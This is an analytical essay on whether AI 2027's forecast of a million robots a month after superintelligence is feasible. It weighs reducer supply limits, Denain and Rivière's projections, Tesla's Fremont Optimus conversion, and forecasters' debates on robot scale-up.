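Reducers are the tightest limit on humanoid production. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and the world makes about 3 million a year, which caps production at 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres and they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in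 2030. That range includes the 24-fold increase required in the race ending, but about two years too late.

Robot design could raise or lower the limit. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. AI 2027's robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement, which suggests they have complicated hands. However, good software can make up for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière give the example of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose robots do high-precision work with plain grippers. A superintelligence might also design robots that don't need the scarce reducers.

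Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) argues that nobody can ramp up one advanced product without ramping up every component that goes into it, along with the mines and transport behind them. This is the most general form of the supply-chain objection, and the article concludes from it that the robot revolution would take decades at best. The article appeared ten months before AI 2027 and was aimed at Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had imagined self-replicating robot factories covering the Nevada desert.

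Most inputs would hardly have to grow for production to reach a million robots a month. A year's output at that rate, twelve million robots of 80 kg each, would weigh just under a million tons, less than 1% of the weight of the world's yearly car production. By Denain and Rivière's count, cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are also plentiful enough. The objection applies to a short list of precision parts and the machines that make them. It becomes much stronger later in the scenario, when the robot economy rivals the human one and has to expand everything at once.

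### How much speed superintelligence has to add

Denain and Rivière's projection covers both factories and parts, and starts at almost the same moment as the race ending. They suppose a demand shock at the end of 2027, when current trends would give about 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Like their wartime comparison, the projection assumes human managers and leaves out robots that build robots. It is not a fully independent check on AI 2027, since Kokotajlo gave feedback on it and Dean's ideas inspired the work on components.

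In the race ending, robot production reaches 12 million a year about twelve months after superintelligence. If all of those robots were humanoids, output would have to grow 60-fold from 200,000 a year, doubling every two months. Denain and Rivière's plausible range is 25- to 50-fold growth in 36 months, or doubling every six to eight months. The AIs would therefore have to achieve slightly more growth than the top of that range in a third of the time.

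But the million includes other machines, and the table shows how much depends on the share of humanoids.

| Humanoid share of the million | Humanoids a year | Doubling time needed | Speed relative to Denain and Rivière's plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 million | 2.0 months | 3.1 to 3.8 times |
| Half | 6 million | 2.4 months | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| A quarter | 3 million | 3.1 months | 2.1 to 2.5 times |
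| A tenth | 1.2 million | 4.6 months | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

A two- to fourfold speed-up from superintelligence therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two forecasts. Forethought allows for the same range from better management, while the scenario's multiple is higher, at about five. The slowdown ending requires a much larger speed-up. Reaching the million with humanoids alone four or five months after February 2028 would mean doubling every three to four weeks, eight to eleven times as fast as Denain and Rivière's range.

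Whether two to four times is realistic depends on which work the AIs can speed up. Forethought estimates that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. But it applies a lower factor of two to four to doubling times, because new factories are hard to build quickly. In Denain and Rivière's projection, building capacity takes up much of 2028. Faster assembly would not help much until the AIs had shortened construction and tooling, where the physical work leaves the least room to save time.

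Robots that build robots would probably add little in that first year, because the new plants need at most a few hundred thousand workers and the scenario has plenty of displaced people looking for jobs. Todd made a similar point to a reader, adding that robot labour would matter more once factories could no longer hire enough people.

The mix of robots may matter as much as the speed-up. If only a tenth of the million robots a month were humanoids, they would need 2.4 times today's output of the scarcest reducers, not far above the doubling that Denain and Rivière expect by 2028 anyway. The other 900,000 would still need factories and parts, but some would be easy to make. The world produced about 16 million drones in 2025, more than a million a month, so the difficulty of the target depends heavily on how many of the scenario's "new robots" are small drones.

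## Robot production since 2025 and forecasters' judgements

Vacuum cleaners and drones made up nearly all of the robots produced worldwide in 2025. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced 33 million wheeled robots that year, most of them vacuum cleaners, along with 16 million drones, 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots) and 16,000 humanoids. The gap between current production and a million robots a month depends on which of these types are counted.

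| What counts as a robot | Monthly output in 2025 | Growth needed for a million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids only | 1,300 | 750-fold |
| Humanoids and quadrupeds | 8,100 | 124-fold |
| Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms | 56,000 | 18-fold |
| All of these and drones | 1.4 million | None |
| All of these, drones and wheeled robots | 4.1 million | None |

AI 2027's count is closest to the third row plus autonomous vehicles. Tesla alone built about 452,000 cars in the second quarter of 2026, or about 150,000 a month, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). It also began making the Cybercab, a purpose-built driverless taxi, in a plant with capacity for more than 125,000 a year. If a superintelligence wrote software that let ordinary new cars drive themselves, American car plants could make close to a million "robots" a month with very little refitting. These cars would satisfy the wording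 of the forecast but do little to help build more factories.

Humanoid output doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. Over the same period, output of quadrupeds doubled every ten months, drones and wheeled robots about every three years, and robot arms every eight years. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, since the machines can't yet do much useful work. But humanoids have grown faster than many products did at a similar stage, and their makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines. If the trend held, the world would make about 64,000 humanoids in 2026 and have about 75 million by 2031.

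Quadrupeds are a better guide, because customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree with about 40% of the market, have cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics. A basic model now costs about $1,600. Humanoids could follow the same path once they are useful enough to buy for work.

### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

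Tesla is now doing the kind of factory conversion that AI 2027 describes, but under human managers. In late January 2026, Elon Musk announced that the company would stop making its Model S and Model X cars and use their production space in Fremont, California, to build its humanoid robot, Optimus. The last cars left the line in early May, according to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Tesla aims to build a million robots a year on the new line.

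Workers removed the old Model S and Model X lines in 46 days. 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026) describes heavy machinery breaking up concrete pits while crews took out robot arms and conveyors. Tesla replaced the old lines with ones bought in Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other parts. The Chinese news service put the whole refit at about four months, but it was writing only two months after Tesla built the last cars, and Tesla was still installing the new lines in July.

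On 21 October Tesla announced that production had started. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these were its first production-quality robots and that it would keep changing the hardware and the manufacturing process.

| Step | Date | Months after the last cars |
|---|---|---|
| Last Model S and X | Early May 2026 | 0 |
| Old lines gone | By early July 2026 | Under 2 |
| Tesla reports first production-quality robots | 21 October 2026 | 5.5 |
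| 20,000 robots a week (Musk's estimate) | October 2027 or later | 17 or more |

Only the events in the first three rows have happened. Tesla has installed most of the million-a-year line, but its third-quarter report gives no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, as 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The report describes the line as in "early ramp" and leaves its capacity blank. On 6 December, Hale (2026) reported in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk had repeated the late-2027 date for production at scale, again without giving a number of robots.

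Musk's earlier targets are a reason for caution. He had predicted 5,000 robots in 2025, a target he probably missed, according to Techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. In October 2025 he planned a million-unit production line by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla is close to having the equipment for that line but at least a year away from the output. It is still constructing a building in Texas for a second line, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year, which would supply most of AI 2027's million a month.

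The Fremont target is more favourable to AI 2027 than the scenario's own assumption of one robot per car. Tesla made about 50,500 cars other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the year to March 2026, including the Cybertruck as well as the S and X. Making a million robots a year in the space that produced some of those cars would mean at least 20 robots per car. The old lines were probably running below capacity, so the ratio at full capacity would be lower. Still, a dozen lines of this size would produce a million robots a month, and Tesla has nearly finished equipping one.

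### Why full production is still a year away

Musk told investors in October that Optimus needed more work on its AI, electromechanical design and reliability, so that it doesn't wear out after a month of use, for instance (Lambert 2026: *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A Tesla engineer singled out the hand and some custom gears. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant wear. Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and then deliver robots to other companies, at first for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, are at least as far along as Tesla.

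Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. It therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. That is roughly as many humanoids as the whole world produced in 2025. Musk says that no company's humanoid can yet do generalised tasks, and that the impressive demonstrations online are pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He has an obvious interest in playing down his rivals, but Denain and Rivière's account of who buys humanoids is consistent with his claim.

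Parts are another cause of delay. In AllMind's transcript of the July call, Musk says that Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. He expected a long, slow start to production because so many of the roughly 10,000 parts were new. This counts against Kokotajlo's argument that a car company could reuse much of what it already buys and makes, since few companies are better placed to do so than Tesla. However, Optimus's complex hands make reuse harder than it would be for a simpler robot.

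### What one refit can show

At Fremont, people stripped a car line and started making humanoids in its place in about five and a half months, close to the six months Kokotajlo guessed a superintelligence would need. AI 2027's claim about the time to a first robot is therefore well supported, at least for one plant. Reaching full output takes longer, as it did at Willow Run, and Tesla's engineers are still changing the design while they try to speed up the line.

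By December 2026 Tesla had built most of a plant, but it did not have the large fleet of robots that AI 2027 predicts such firms will have by 2027. If Musk keeps to his schedule, Tesla will have that fleet near the end of 2027, about when superintelligence arrives in the scenario's race ending.

A superintelligence would help most with the robot's AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours to imagine Optimus connected to a data centre, with superintelligences steering its arms as it welds or drives screws. That would remove much of the need for an academy. A superintelligence might also design a better hand. Testing a hand for wear would still mean using it until it fails, but the AIs could test thousands at once and run them harder than any customer would.

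One refit is weak evidence about doing a dozen at once. Tesla owned the plant, had been developing the robot for years and was planning the line months before it announced the closure. It could also buy the German equipment it wanted. Twelve companies refitting plants in the same summer would compete for the same machines, and their suppliers would need to expand too.

Fremont is a useful test of the scenario's speed-up because Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Musk's estimate implies at least 21 months from the January announcement to full output there. Half of that is ten or eleven months, which fits the year in the race ending if the AIs can convert a dozen plants in parallel. The slowdown ending's four or five months would require four to five times Musk's pace. Both multiples are minimums because Musk said the ramp could take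 longer.

### Patel's case for 2040

Patel based his guess of 2040 for a robot economy that could run without people on how he thinks technology develops. He told Kokotajlo and Alexander that inventors mostly tinker, often before anyone understands the theory. The steam engine, for example, came before thermodynamics. He also argued that progress in one field depends on progress in others. If curing cancer requires simulating a cell, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to develop modern computer chips, and with them much of a modern economy. Patel added that China grew quickly by copying Western technology, whereas the AIs would have nobody to copy.

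Kokotajlo agrees that the AIs would need a lot of real-world experience, but he thinks they would get it faster, because there would be about a million of them, thinking 50 or 100 times as fast as people and learning more from each experiment. Alexander expects them to be better at choosing which experiments to run. He also cites Wright's law, under which a production process improves with each doubling of the number of units made, and a manufacturer making a million robots a month would already have had plenty of practice.

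Most of Patel's examples concern inventing something new, so they are stronger objections to the scenario's later technologies, such as nanobots, than to its robots. Humanoids, gearboxes and car plants already exist, so reaching the first million robots a month largely means making more of them. His doubts are more relevant to self-sufficiency, which includes chipmaking and everything that supplies it.

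When Alexander asked whether a million robots a month would still leave some other bottleneck, Patel said it was hard to reason about and compared it to a Roman emperor ordering an industrial revolution without knowing the next step. Kokotajlo liked the comparison. The industrial revolution took about 2,000 years to arrive, and he wondered whether modern people sent back to Rome could achieve it in 200 years, a tenfold speed-up, or in 20, but neither side had a way to settle the question.

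Rodriguez pressed Kokotajlo on more ordinary delays, such as lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new tools. Kokotajlo said they would slow things down "enormously", and that this was why the build-up takes a whole year. He argued that the wartime record already includes such obstacles, so applying a speed-up to that record accounts for them. This is fair for obstacles that better planning can clear, but less convincing for courts and elections, which run on fixed calendars that planning can't shorten.

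### Bodies or brains

Lee and Cotra's debate in Asterisk is also about self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and has a median of 50 years. They also discuss scaling up robot production. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

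Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. Six years earlier he had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but they still aren't, and Lee suspects that reliability, upkeep and thin profits held them back. He makes a similar point about Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will take years to spread. A humanoid robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying. For most jobs, a simpler machine can already do 90% of the work, with a person doing the rest.

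Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and that these are not very useful mainly because their AI is poor. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. In her view, better AI would make existing robot bodies more useful, and the question would then be how many the world needs. Lee agrees that growth in manufacturing is fairly predictable once it starts, but doubts that anyone can predict how long it takes to make a robot reliable. Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, he notes, and the remaining 1% took much longer than people expected.

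Tesla's list of problems gives some support to both Cotra and Lee, because the AI is unfinished and the hands wear out. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence arrives before the main ramp in robot production, which removes Cotra's bottleneck. Lee's remains, and it depends on how quickly superintelligent engineers could make a robot's body durable.

Their numbers are closer to the scenario's than they look. If production reached a million a month a year after superintelligence and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million about four years after superintelligence. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is 2.5 to five times as long, and Kokotajlo guesses that superintelligence would speed things up about fivefold. The comparison somewhat favors the scenario, because Lee means robots with human abilities and AI 2027 counts every kind.

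Lee also accepts that an AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. In AI 2027, AIs similarly coach the human staff of the first factories, so Lee's long timeline for self-sufficiency is compatible with a much earlier surge in robot production.

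### Later dates, same lag

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody works out how long a particular technology would take to build under stated assumptions about AI. The only public example it identifies is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labour could double within weeks. The same kind of analysis would suit robot production. Denain and Rivière also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting site, on a series of public questions about the future of robotics, released with their report in April 2026.

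Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence slipped to 2028 while the team was writing AI 2027, and by the 80,000 Hours interview in October 2025 it was 2029. He attributed the change mostly to an improved model, but also cited two studies by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One found that the length of coding task AIs could complete was doubling about every six months, which gave him a trend to extrapolate. The other found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were working faster. He still gave an 80% to 90% chance of artificial general intelligence within roughly ten years.

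He did not change the one-year lag between superintelligence and robots. In the same interview he defended this lag, and the guess of a fivefold speed-up behind it, but said it could be faster or slower. With a 2029 median, the lag would put production of a million robots a month in about 2030 or later.

A delay would also make the lag easier to achieve, because the robot industry would be bigger when superintelligence arrived. Denain and Rivière's trend gives 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. Two more years of doubling every nine months would raise that to about 1.3 million. To reach an annual rate of 12 million one year after that with humanoids alone, output would have to double every 3.7 months, instead of every two months without the delay.
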